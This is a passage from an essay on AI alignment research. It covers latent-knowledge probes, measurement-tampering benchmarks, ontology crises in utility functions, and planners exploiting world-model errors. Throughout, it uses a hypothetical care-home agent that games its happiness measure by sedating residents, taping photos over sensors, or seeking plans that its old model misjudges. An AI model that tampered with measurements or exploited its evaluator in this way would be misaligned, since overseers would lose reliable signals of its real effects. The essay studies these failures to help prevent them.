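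The experiment is easier than ARC's problem in three ways. Each model had to give correct answers for Alice, so its training ensured that the truth remained available inside it. Bob's mistakes follow a simple rule, whereas a human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from misleading evidence. The probes were trained on correct labels, so the experiment does not test the case in which human errors make the simulator fit the labels better than the translator does.

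### Faked measurements and planted secrets

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a setup closer to the care home. Models learn to predict several measurements that stand in for an outcome, as smiles and button presses stand in for happiness. Probes and other detection methods train on examples where the measurements are accurate, then must predict the outcome in cases where the measurements may be misleading.

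Mallen and colleagues point out that nobody trains these models on the true outcome, whereas they had trained their own models on Alice's answers. Success on the benchmark would therefore be better evidence that ordinary training produces a variable for the outcome. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may never have represented the outcome. The benchmark also uses fixed examples instead of an agent that searches for ways to fool the sensors. Roger and colleagues list training such an agent among the most important next steps.

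Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. The model keeps only one word secret, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

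*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report information contained in the model, instead of training a separate network to interpret its activations. The persona can use the model's internal states directly, but its reports are ordinary text, so it too may give the answer its trainers would approve instead of describing the facts.

*MechELK* (2026) combines quirky models with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models trained on human writing tend to repeat common falsehoods. These questions are closer to ARC's concern than Bob's arithmetic is, because people actually believe the wrong answers. The evaluation also measures how often a method falsely detects hidden knowledge, and whether it finds similar directions when the same question is phrased differently. A designer would want both checks before using a probe's output as a goal. But experimenters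 can score these tests only because they already know the answers, and nobody has a set of correct answers about a resident's private mood.

### Other models and other seeds

A designer who has found the right direction in one network would like to reuse that work in the next. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which capable networks come to represent things in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from images and another from text, because they all model the same world. Researchers test this by comparing which items each network places close together, for instance by checking whether both put a dog near a wolf and far from a teapot.

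Critics dispute how much of the measured similarity is real. Some comparisons fit a linear map from one network's representations to the other's. If each network represents an item with 4,000 numbers and the researchers compare only 1,000 items, such a map can almost always match the two networks perfectly, even if they have nothing in common. A fair test needs to score the map on items that weren't used to fit it, or compare its score with the scores that unrelated networks of the same size would get.

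Even when two networks really agree about which items are close together, the same number in each can represent different variables. Rotating one network's representation so that it mixes mood with politeness leaves all the distances between residents unchanged, but a utility function that uses the first number would then refer to mood in one network and to the mixture in the other.

The designer needs a way to translate between models' representations. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues showed that a translation from one text model's embeddings to another's can sometimes be learned without any examples of the same text embedded by both. A probe built for the first model could then, in principle, be used on the second.

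A method like this has to align the two sets of embeddings by their overall shape, which works only if the shapes fit together in just one way. LeJEPA's training aims for a perfectly round cloud of embeddings, which looks the same after any rotation, so matching two such clouds by shape would not reveal which direction represents mood. The designer would need new labels or some residents represented in both models.

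A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers use these features to look for concepts, as Cywiński and colleagues did when they searched for the secret word. However, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same network and data found different features when only the random seed, which determines their starting values, was different. A specification that refers to "feature 4,217" would therefore depend partly on chance, even before anyone retrained the model.

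Different networks can also agree on the wrong variable. All five types of network that Vafa and colleagues trained on Othello tended to group together boards with the same legal moves. Their designs were quite different, but they were trained on the same task, which rewarded this shortcut. Similarly, if several care-home models all contained a strong variable for smiling, that would not show that the variable represents happiness.

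### Presence, readability, fact and stability

These experiments address four separate questions, and a good answer to one says little about the others.

| Question | Encouraging evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: does the model contain the variable? | AlphaZero's network contains familiar chess concepts and others that grandmasters could begin to learn | A network predicted orbits almost perfectly but did not apply Newton's law when trained further on forces |
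| Readability: can people find it? | One direction in a set of embeddings identifies the more pleasant scenario in 73.9% of pairs | The success of a probe can depend on the choice of examples or on how people describe the variable |
| Fact or report: does a probe follow the truth when the two differ? | Probes trained on easy questions recover about three quarters of the gap on hard ones | The experimenters trained the models to keep both the truth and a simple false answer |
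| Stability: does the variable carry over? | A method can translate between text embeddings without paired examples | Sparse autoencoders find different features in the same network |

The direct evidence on happiness mainly concerns readability and comes from short texts that state what happened to someone. The best evidence that probes can follow the truth comes from questions with checkable answers, such as sums and the locations of cities. None of these experiments applies all four tests to a single variable. A designer would need the variable to pass all four in the same model, before the agent learns anything new or begins to optimise it.

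## When the model's ontology changes

Suppose the designer of the care-home agent has found a variable for happiness and tested it thoroughly, and the agent keeps learning. Most of what it learns changes only probabilities, such as how likely a resident is to be happy today. Sometimes, though, an ontology change occurs, in which the model replaces or revises the states, objects and variables it uses to describe the world. The post *model splintering formalism* defines a model as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. In those terms, ordinary learning adjusts the distribution, while an ontology change alters the features, possibly including the one the goal refers to.

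The model's ontology can change even when nothing in the care home does. This differs from the earlier case of the resident on a new sedative, where the model stayed the same but the situation was unfamiliar.

### Kinds of ontology change

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that researchers have treated several problems of very different difficulty as one. Four kinds of change matter most for a utility function.

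| Kind of change | Example | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Finer detail | Heat turns out to be the disordered motion of particles | The old variable can be calculated from new ones |
| Replaced basic entities | Nuclei and quantum fields take the place of indivisible atoms | The objects that the goal counts are no longer in the model |
| A concept that splits | Carbon turns out to include carbon-12 and carbon-14 | More than one new variable could take over the old one's role |
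| A concept that refers to nothing | There are no ghosts | No new variable is an obvious successor |

Adding finer detail is the easiest kind of change when a "bridge law" links each old term to a new one, as the molecular theory does for heat. Pain is harder because different patterns of brain activity can all be pain, so no single law identifies it. Pärnpuu counts changes between whole theories among the difficult cases. Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict the motion of the planets, but on the view he takes from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, no logical relation connects their concepts. An agent moving between such theories might have to understand both rather than translate one into the other. His example of a goal that refers to nothing is an instruction to find his sister, when he has none.

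A single discovery can bring about several kinds of change. Nuclear physics replaced the indivisible atom, and it also split carbon into isotopes.

### The diamond maximiser

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, the AI alignment website that Yudkowsky started, uses this discovery as its main example. Programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics build an agent to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. In the agent's model, each atom is an object with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects.

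Experiments then reveal that atoms have nuclei. If the new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects, the count is zero for every plan, and the agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another. A person would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and treats how to automate it as an open problem. A real agent would probably meet the problem well before it discovered new physics, since finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds would be enough to cause it.

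An agent might seem to avoid this problem if it assigns prior probability only to universes made of indivisible atoms. Its beliefs and its utility function then share one ontology. Because it can never adopt a nuclear model, its utility function always applies.

Arbital describes such an agent, a variant of AIXI called AIXI-atomic. It has to explain the results of quantum experiments with indivisible atoms, so its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and it is hard to guess what it would do.

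Keeping the ontology fixed doesn't help. An agent could give nuclear universes a probability of 0.99 but assign the same utility, c, to everything that could happen in them. If a plan has utility U in atomic universes, its expected utility is 0.99c + 0.01U. The first term is the same for every plan, so the agent ranks plans by U alone, just as it would if it gave nuclear universes no probability. AIXI-atomic therefore acts like an agent that correctly thinks the universe is probably nuclear but is indifferent to what happens in it.

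So the objection is right that the agent never faces a crisis, but the designer does, because the agent's goal no longer concerns the diamonds that the designer wanted. The objection also doesn't apply to agents like Hibbard's, which select whichever program best explains their history and may later select one with different variables.

### Translating utility with a stochastic map

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposes a way to carry a utility function from one model to another. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. The resulting state produces an observation, with probabilities given by another matrix, A. Both models have the same actions and observations, so only the hidden states differ.

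The old model, O₀, comes with a utility function U. De Blanc looks for a stochastic map φ, which takes each state of the new model, O₁, to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The map runs from new to old because the agent needs a utility for each new state. It gets one by averaging:

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ P(old state | s) · U(old state), summed over the old states.

If φ sends a new state to "happy" with probability 0.7 and to "unhappy" with probability 0.3, and U is 1 for "happy" and 0 for "unhappy", then the new state has a utility of 0.7.

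De Blanc wants φ to meet three requirements:

- It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states.
- If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in how they label their states, φ should match each state with its counterpart.
- If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly do this.

The third matters most. Both models describe the same reality, so de Blanc expects them to resemble it and therefore each other.

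To find φ he also needs a map from old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it may not be an exact inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other through these maps. To predict what action x does in the new model, the agent translates the new state into old terms with φ, applies the old model's T₀ˣ, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to what T₁ˣ gives directly. The models should also predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The agent therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

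Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is Σ p · ln(p/q). It is zero when p and q agree and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. De Blanc adds up the divergences for every starting state. (His printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ where this one has A₀φ, and makes the matching change in the last term. Those products are undefined, because A₀ produces observations and φ⁻¹ can only translate states. The version here follows his explanation in the text.)

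### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A simple search from random starting points found several solutions. The best of ten runs gave this φ, and the last row shows the resulting utilities.

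| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The end cells of the old corridor correspond to the end cells of the new one, and the new middle cell counts as roughly half of each old interior cell. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as the designer would expect. The translation would be less clean if the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 3. Its new utilities would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so it would head for new cell 4 but value the middle cell about half as much.

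In the other direction, φ⁻¹ sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715, to new cell 3 with probability 0.270 and to new cell 1 with probability 0.014. Suppose the agent is in old cell 2 and moves left. The old model puts it in cell 1 for certain. If we translate its position into the new model, move it left there and translate back, it ends up in old cell 1 with probability 0.715 + 0.014, or about 0.73, and otherwise in old cell 2. This step adds −ln 0.73, or about 0.32, to the total divergence.

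φ⁻¹ has to send old cell 2 to new cell 3 with some probability. Moving left from new cell 4 leads to new cell 3, and with the φ in the table, the translated prediction for this move passes through old cells 3 and 2. If φ⁻¹ always sent old cell 2 to new cell 2, the translated prediction would give new cell 3 zero probability, and the divergence would be infinite.

Multiplying the matrices gives the probabilities of where a round trip between the models ends. If an agent translates an old cell into the new model and back, the probability of returning to the same cell is 1, 0.85, 0.86 and 1 for the four cells in order. (De Blanc prints 0.137 as the probability of starting in old cell 3 and returning to cell 1. His own matrices give 0.001, and with 0.137 the probabilities for cell 3 would add up to more than 1.) Round trips from the new model are less reliable than De Blanc suggests when he calls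 them nearly perfect too. The middle of the five cells returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28, because the old model has no middle cell.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover agents that acquire new sensors. He imagines designers using it before they switch the agent on. They would write a utility function for one model they understand and translate it to every other model the agent might adopt. The agent would then start with a complete utility function, but only for the models that somebody had thought to include.

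### Where structure cannot decide

The corridor example is a case of finer detail. In a second example, an agent's model of a care home has two states, "happy" and "unhappy", which last all day. The agent later learns, perhaps from a new blood test, that some of the residents it had called happy are acting. Its new model has three states, "happy", "acting happy" and "unhappy". Actors smile as often as happy residents and respond identically to everything the agent can do, so the earlier data could not have separated the two groups.

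If the agent applies de Blanc's criterion to the original actions and observations, the best φ maps both "happy" and "acting happy" to the old state "happy". The new utilities are 1, 1 and 0. The agent is now indifferent between making a resident happy and persuading her to act happy, so it will choose whichever is easier, even though its new model represents them as different states.

Both new states match the old one equally well, so the map isn't at fault. The split between carbon-12 and carbon-14 has the same form, but someone who wants diamonds for jewellery may be content with either isotope, while someone who wants happy residents does not want actors. Comparing the models' structure can't give the right answer in both cases, because the answer depends on why the designer wanted the thing. Arbital similarly points out that people who know which of a person's mental abilities a chimpanzee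 shares still have to decide how much the chimpanzee matters.

If the actors sometimes responded differently, the criterion could separate them. But it would still do so by comparing predictions, and a state could behave differently without being worse.

A goal about ghosts causes a different problem. A resident might believe in the ghosts of her ancestors and light incense every evening to keep them content. An agent that shares her belief and her goal has a model with two states, "incense burning, ghosts content" and "no incense, ghosts restless". When it learns that there are no ghosts, its new model has the states "incense burning" and "no incense". The two models have exactly the same structure, so de Blanc's second requirement makes φ match their states one to one. The agent therefore gives burning incense a utility of 1 and keeps lighting it, even though there are no ghosts to keep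 content.

Perhaps that is what the resident would want. She may also light incense because her family always has, or because she likes the smell, and we can't tell from her behaviour which reason matters most. If the ghosts were a small part of what she cared about, she could drop them and keep everything else. The problem is harder if her reasons for being honest and hard-working also depend on what the ghosts would think. A good enough model of her might predict how she will react to the news. But she may not trust her first reaction, and might want time or advice before deciding what to value now. An agent that acts on the predicted reaction takes that decision away from her.

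### Applying the specification again

Hibbard's design suggests matching the original specification to each new model, which is simpler than translation because the agent doesn't need a mapping from the old variables to the new ones. Arbital gives a description of diamond that might survive a change in physics. The agent could look for things made of six smaller things X, near six Y and six Z, which share some of their X with four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. A program that searches for this pattern could find diamond without being given the model's representation of it in advance.

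The example also shows that a specification can decide something nobody intended it to decide. If "six of each" refers to electrons, protons and neutrons, it describes carbon-12, so the program would exclude carbon-14, which has eight neutrons. In Hibbard's own small world, "the variable that neither o nor p shows" switches from r to w when the agent describes the world differently, and the match looks as good as before.

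A commenter on Arbital's page thinks the diamond example makes the problem look harder than it is, because it tempts people to define the goal by hand in a particular model, which everyone agrees won't work. The commenter argues that if an agent can learn what the word "programmer" refers to, the same ability should let it find programmers again under a new theory of physics. This argument is persuasive for ordinary nouns, and natural latents give some reason to expect that the new model will still contain everyday variables. But the argument depends on the agent learning the word from how people use it. If the agent learned "happy" from labelled smiles, after the split it will find two variables that fit the labels equally well.

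Rebinding may also give a planning agent a motive to influence the next match. Arbital therefore calls for a proof that the agent has no incentive to bring about a world in which the program identifies something convenient. It also proposes that the agent treat the boundaries of the valued category as a fact about the past, which its actions cannot change.

### Keeping the old model as a judge

The agent could instead use its new model to predict what it would observe under each plan, and its old model to evaluate those observations by inferring how happy the residents are. The utility function then never needs translating. This works perfectly in the corridor because the agent can see when it is at the right end.

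In the care home example, evaluating outcomes with the old model loses much of the benefit of a model-based utility function. The old model can account for a photograph that the agent has taped over the lens, because it represents how photographs work, but it can't account for a deception that it has no concept for. If the agent uses its new model to discover a drug that makes miserable people smile, the old model will infer from the smiles that they are happy. The agent can then use the new model to search for plans that the old one misjudges, and it can find more of them as it learns.

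### Redefining the value in new terms

When people learn what something consists of, they usually go on valuing it. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky argues that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y should take X's place in the utility function. He imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth doesn't exist, only particles, but by default they should conclude that warmth has been moving particles all along, and value those.

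He presents this as a claim about what people should do, because consistency doesn't require it. Someone who stops caring about warmth altogether also has consistent values. He appeals to people who haven't yet decided and would rather not end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

For the diamond maximiser, the rule gives the expected answer that nuclei with six protons inherit the value of carbon. It is less definite when one concept splits into two. People who had used "warmth" for both a fireplace and a chilli pepper might decide that there are two valuable kinds of warmth, or discovering the difference might change how they feel about one of them, and the rule doesn't determine which.

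When a concept refers to nothing, Yudkowsky distinguishes an original feeling from a theory built on a mistake. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and concluded that they valued this fluid. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they should go back to their liking for warmth and ask what it applies to in the real world, rather than look for the most similar thing in physics, which might be electricity. He treats the belief that goodness is whatever God commands in the same way. The resident with the incense could likewise go back to what her ancestors meant to her, instead of looking for the nearest substitute for a ghost.

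People can go back like this because their feelings are older than their theories. An agent whose utility function is defined on the variable "caloric" can do so only if its designers have kept a record of what they wanted the variable for.

Sometimes there may be nothing to redefine, because the new model describes the same phenomena without a single variable for the concept. Depression, for example, might be a set of symptoms that make one another worse, with no underlying condition that causes them all. A person who wants an AI to reduce depression needs good grounds to believe that its estimates follow the truth better than her own do, much as a patient may trust an experienced psychiatrist. She doesn't need the AI to have a variable for depression. The standard has to be the truth as she understands it, because an AI that only had to agree with her estimates could succeed by convincing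 her that the depression was cured.

### Detecting the change and asking

If the right answer depends on what the designer wanted, the agent could notice that its concepts have changed, act cautiously, and ask. It then needs answers only for the ambiguities it meets, not a definition of "happy" for every possible world. A diamond maximiser that rarely finds carbon-14 can leave open whether diamonds made of it count. Arbital also recommends asking rather than maximising a weighted mixture of the possible meanings, particularly when those meanings would lead to different plans.

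De Blanc's maps could help detect a split. In the care-home example, φ⁻¹ sends the old state "happy" to "happy" and "acting happy" with probability 0.5 each, which is a sign that one valued state now has two equal successors. But φ⁻¹ also divided old cell 2 in the corridor between new cells, and nobody needed to ask about that. An agent that asked about every division would ask far too often, and to pick out the important ones it would need some idea of what people care about.

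Some agents have no obvious moment at which to ask. AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation. Its calculations don't distinguish this shift from any other.

A change that people don't notice could be worse than a dramatic breakdown. Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 classification by Armstrong, which gives the highest danger rating to a change that leaves the old utility function in place but adds a lot of noise, because people would find it hard to detect. A completely scrambled goal that the agent can still pursue ranks slightly lower, since people might notice how strange it is. Armstrong rates the danger as low if the agent can't influence its scrambled goal at all. That rating may be too low, because an agent that is unsure whether it has any influence could gather resources to find out.

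The agent also has to know whom to ask. Arbital points out that "programmer" is itself a concept in the agent's model. If the specification describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms and the new model contains only quantum fields, the agent can no longer identify the people who were supposed to help it. The programmers would also need to understand the question, which is easy if it is about "acting happy" but might not be if it is about a new theory of physics.

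### Avoiding a utility function over worlds

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against an assumption behind most of these proposals, that a rational agent's utility function assigns a number to each complete physical configuration of the universe. Under that assumption, any change in physics changes what the function applies to. The paper instead attaches expected values directly to statements, such as "the residents are happy", without deriving them from a list of possible worlds. Discovering nuclei would then add new statements and could leave the value of this one unchanged.

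This removes the need to rewrite every utility in terms of particles. It still doesn't settle a split. Suppose the agent gives "the resident is happy", in the old sense, a value of 0.8. It then learns that 90% of such cases are genuine and 10% are acting. For its values to remain consistent, the two new values, x for genuine happiness and y for acting, must satisfy

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.8.

Setting both x and y to 0.8 satisfies this equation, and so does setting x to 0.85 and y to 0.35. Because there is one equation for two unknowns, the agent needs information from outside its old values to choose a solution.

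### Probes after further training

Experiments can partly show how much a trained network's variables change. Most of the evidence comes from language models, because developers usually train a base model to predict text and then train it further as an assistant or for reasoning. Researchers can fit a probe before the further training and apply it afterwards.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with probes that detect harmful requests. He trained them on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned chat model and a model that had learned to reason from examples written by a stronger model. He measured AUC, the ranking score used in the Alice and Bob experiments, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC on the base models was between 0.88 and 0.93. On the successors it changed by −0.011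 to +0.027, and on a separate set of prompts by −0.015 to +0.053.

The probes kept working although the representation had changed. In each model, Tsatsos found the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one, which further training rotated by 17° to 35°. If the two kinds of request formed equal round clouds and rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% for a rotation of 30°. On the reasoning models, the probes kept between 88% and 98%, more than cos θ in every case. Part of the rotation was probably into directions that don't affect the probes' output. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by comparable amounts, so a large angle doesn't by itself mean that a probe has failed.

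However, AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and their level shifted. With the same threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmful-sounding but benign requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A utility function that turned such a score into a probability of happiness would weigh risks differently after the training, even if it still ranked the residents correctly.

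Results for sparse autoencoders, the feature dictionaries described earlier, are similar, with some exceptions. Tsatsos reports that when Kissane and colleagues applied a dictionary made for the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version, it preserved 98.85% of the model's performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary made for the chat version. On one Gemma model, the base dictionary worked poorly. Tsatsos also cites a 2026 study by Galichin and colleagues, which found that features from the base model stayed relevant after chat training but became active in different patterns, a change they call "feature drift". A designer who had attached utility to such a feature would still find it in the model, but it might respond to different things.

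Changes may also be concentrated in a few places. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), further training a language model on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features tied to particular abilities. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares base and chat models and relates its results to a wider finding that further training mostly adjusts existing capabilities instead of creating new ones. This is reassuring unless the further training concerns a variable the goal refers to. For example, a care-home agent that trains on recordings of residents may well revise its variables for mood more than its other variables.

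The first phase of training, when a model acquires most of its concepts, is a harder test. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early versions of a model to forecast its benchmark performance, then applied them to later versions. One kind of probe still reached an AUC of about 0.75 on the final version, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56, not far above chance. On a second model, a probe trained at step 400,000 scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Whether a probe keeps working as the model trains therefore depends partly on the probe's design.

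Further training can also change how a model uses a variable that it keeps. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their further-trained versions. When the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes separated the two kinds well, but the answers did not, and on average further training made the answers worse. Probes also identified the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models failed to use it in their answers, and further training fixed this. In another experiment, training on 2,000 labelled examples changed the direction of the answers but barely affected the probes that read the text itself. A designer therefore shouldn't rely on a model's answers about happiness alone to judge whether an update has changed the underlying variable.

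Tsatsos and Laubrock score their probes against labels that stay the same before and after the training, so their method cannot reveal a split in a concept. Labelled examples can separate happiness from its appearance only if they include residents who are acting happy, and people may not know to collect such examples before the model has drawn the distinction.

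## What optimisation does to an imperfectly located variable

Suppose the designer has found a variable that passes every test and keeps its meaning as the agent learns. The agent then searches for plans that raise the variable's value. The tests measured how often the variable was right on a collected set of cases, but the search picks out the plans with the highest values. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the variable is wrong about it. Researchers call the breakdown of a good indicator under strong optimisation Goodhart failure.

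### A variable that is right 99.9% of the time

Suppose the care-home agent considers 1,000,000 plans, of which only 100 would make the residents happy. The variable flags all 100, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 plans. It is right on 99.9% of plans, yet only 100 of the about 1,100 plans it flags are good, so an agent that picks a flagged plan at random picks a good one about 9% of the time.

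Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. A variable with the same error rates, tested on 1,000 happy residents and 1,000 unhappy ones, would make about one mistake, and 99.9% of the residents it flagged would be happy. The search does worse because good plans are rare. If the designer cut the rate of false flags to 0.01%, half of the flagged plans would be good. If good plans then became ten times rarer, the share would fall back to 9%.

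Missed cases do much less damage than false flags. If the variable missed 90 of the 100 good plans but flagged no bad ones, the agent would still have 10 good plans to choose from, and it needs only one. A diamond maximiser that recognised only stones cut like gems would overlook most diamond but still make real diamonds. A variable can therefore match a concept rather poorly and still be safe to optimise, provided that the cases it scores highest are real instances of the concept.

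A maximiser, however, takes the plan with the highest score rather than picking at random. If the good plans score at most 0.95 and one of the 1,000 bad ones scores 0.99, it will always choose the bad one. A longer search has more chances to find such a plan.

### Wrong variables and wrong forecasts

The agent can overrate a plan because the variable differs from the intended concept. For example, it may correctly predict that a sedative will make residents smile, and count the smiles as happiness. It can also overrate a plan because its world model mispredicts the effects, as when it wrongly expects a garden party to cheer everyone up. A more accurate world model would prevent the mistake about the party but not the one about the sedative.

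Kim restates a standard result from causal inference, that a model trained only to predict what happens may wrongly forecast what would happen if somebody acted differently. For example, recordings might show that residents with many visitors are happier, mainly because cheerful people attract visitors. A model that learned only this correlation would overestimate how much sending strangers to visit would improve residents' happiness.

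In a real system it can be hard to tell which kind of error caused a failure. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) separates the kinds of error in a toy environment with two rooms joined by a door. The planner scored each plan by how far the predicted final state was from the representation of a goal image, as JEPA planners usually do. It reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away.

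The main problem was the score, not the forecasts. The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the error in the predicted state was only 19% of the error from guessing that nothing had moved. But the score hardly changed beyond a true distance of about 80 units from the goal, and beyond about 120 it started to improve as the agent moved away. In 26 of 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

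The model nevertheless contained the right information, since a linear probe could read the agent's position almost perfectly. Singh left the model unchanged and replaced only the score:

| How the planner scores a predicted state | Goals reached, 100 steps away |
|---|---|
| Distance between whole representations | 26% |
| Distance between positions read by a linear probe | 88% |
| Number of steps to the goal, estimated by a small network | 98% |

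The step estimator tracked straight-line distance less accurately than the probe did, but it led to better plans because it added 24% for crossing the wall. Planning required an estimate of how hard the goal was to reach, and position was only a close substitute for that.

The two kinds of error can also combine. On a version of the model with less accurate forecasts, the step estimator's average error rose from about 10 frames on states inferred from real images to 18 on predicted states. Training the estimator on predicted states as well nearly closed this gap, but the planner still reached only 34% of goals, compared with 70% with the linear probe. A happiness probe would face the same difficulty, because the designer would fit it to residents the agent had observed and the planner would apply it to predicted ones. The evidence comes from one simple environment and one training run per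 model, so it does not show how often the score is the weak point elsewhere.

### How planners exploit model errors

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested what happens when a planner searches for longer. They used the cross-entropy method, which tries 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model scores best, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. On 148 problems in which an agent had to get past a wall, they ran the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round.

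The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after the standard 30, and 28% after 60. The model's predicted cost kept falling over the standard 30 rounds. On 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point, it later replaced the working plan with one that failed.

The exploited error came from the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both, and the planner exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real. It averaged 85% after 10 rounds, but only 44% after 20.

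This happened in only some of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the underlying mechanism, in which a planner keeps returning to action sequences that the model's errors make look better than they are. The paper does not claim that every optimised plan relies on such errors.

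Average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a correlation between predicted and actual rankings covers all candidate plans, whereas the planner uses only those with the lowest predicted cost. The model's errors on those plans matter most, just as the 1,000 false flags matter more than the 999,000 plans correctly left unflagged.

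These failures are also hard to detect from the model's predictions. On the wall task, its predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors of unusual states scored no higher than 0.63 on either of the two tasks examined, because the failing plans led to predicted states that looked normal. In the Alice and Bob experiments, a detector of unusual activations worked well, but nobody had searched for prompts that would get past it.

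*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studied planners that adjust each action by calculating how a small change to it would affect the predicted result. These planners also found plans that worked in the model and failed in the simulator. On a maze task, the cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between results in the model and in the simulator. Tian and colleagues also found no lost solutions on the maze task, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on the wall task. Whether a planner exploits errors probably depends on which errors the model has, as well as on the search method.

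### What reduces the exploitation

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the wall task.

| Remedy | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range seen in training | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise plans on which five models disagree | 61% |
| Check the plan's actions against its predicted states | 76% |
| Retrain the model on corrected positions | 82–85% |

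The check that achieved 76% uses a small extra network to estimate, from successive predicted states, the total of the actions that would lead from one state to the next. The check penalises a plan if its actions do not add up to this total. It added at most 3.1% to planning time. It did not significantly improve planners that rarely lost good solutions, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52% with the check.

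It also applies only to wrong forecasts. A plan to sedate the residents would pass, because the drug would have the effect the model predicts.

Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the model. In the first, they ran the planner's plans in a simulator and added the true results to the training data. This raised success on the maze from 68% to 88% but made no difference on two other tasks. In the second, they trained the model on small changes to states and actions that made its predictions as wrong as possible. Success rose to 98% on the maze, and from 76% to 92% and from 80% to 96% on the other two tasks. They attribute the improvement to smoother predictions, which leave fewer places where a planner can get stuck on a bad plan. Correcting mistakes that a search has already found may therefore not prevent it from finding others.

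Frequent replanning helps too. When the agent on the wall task could see where it had ended up and replan, its success rose to 88% without the check, although each search was also shorter. A care-home agent could recover from a failed garden party in the same way, but not from a plan that did permanent harm or whose failure never showed in its observations.

### Compared with a goal about reported happiness

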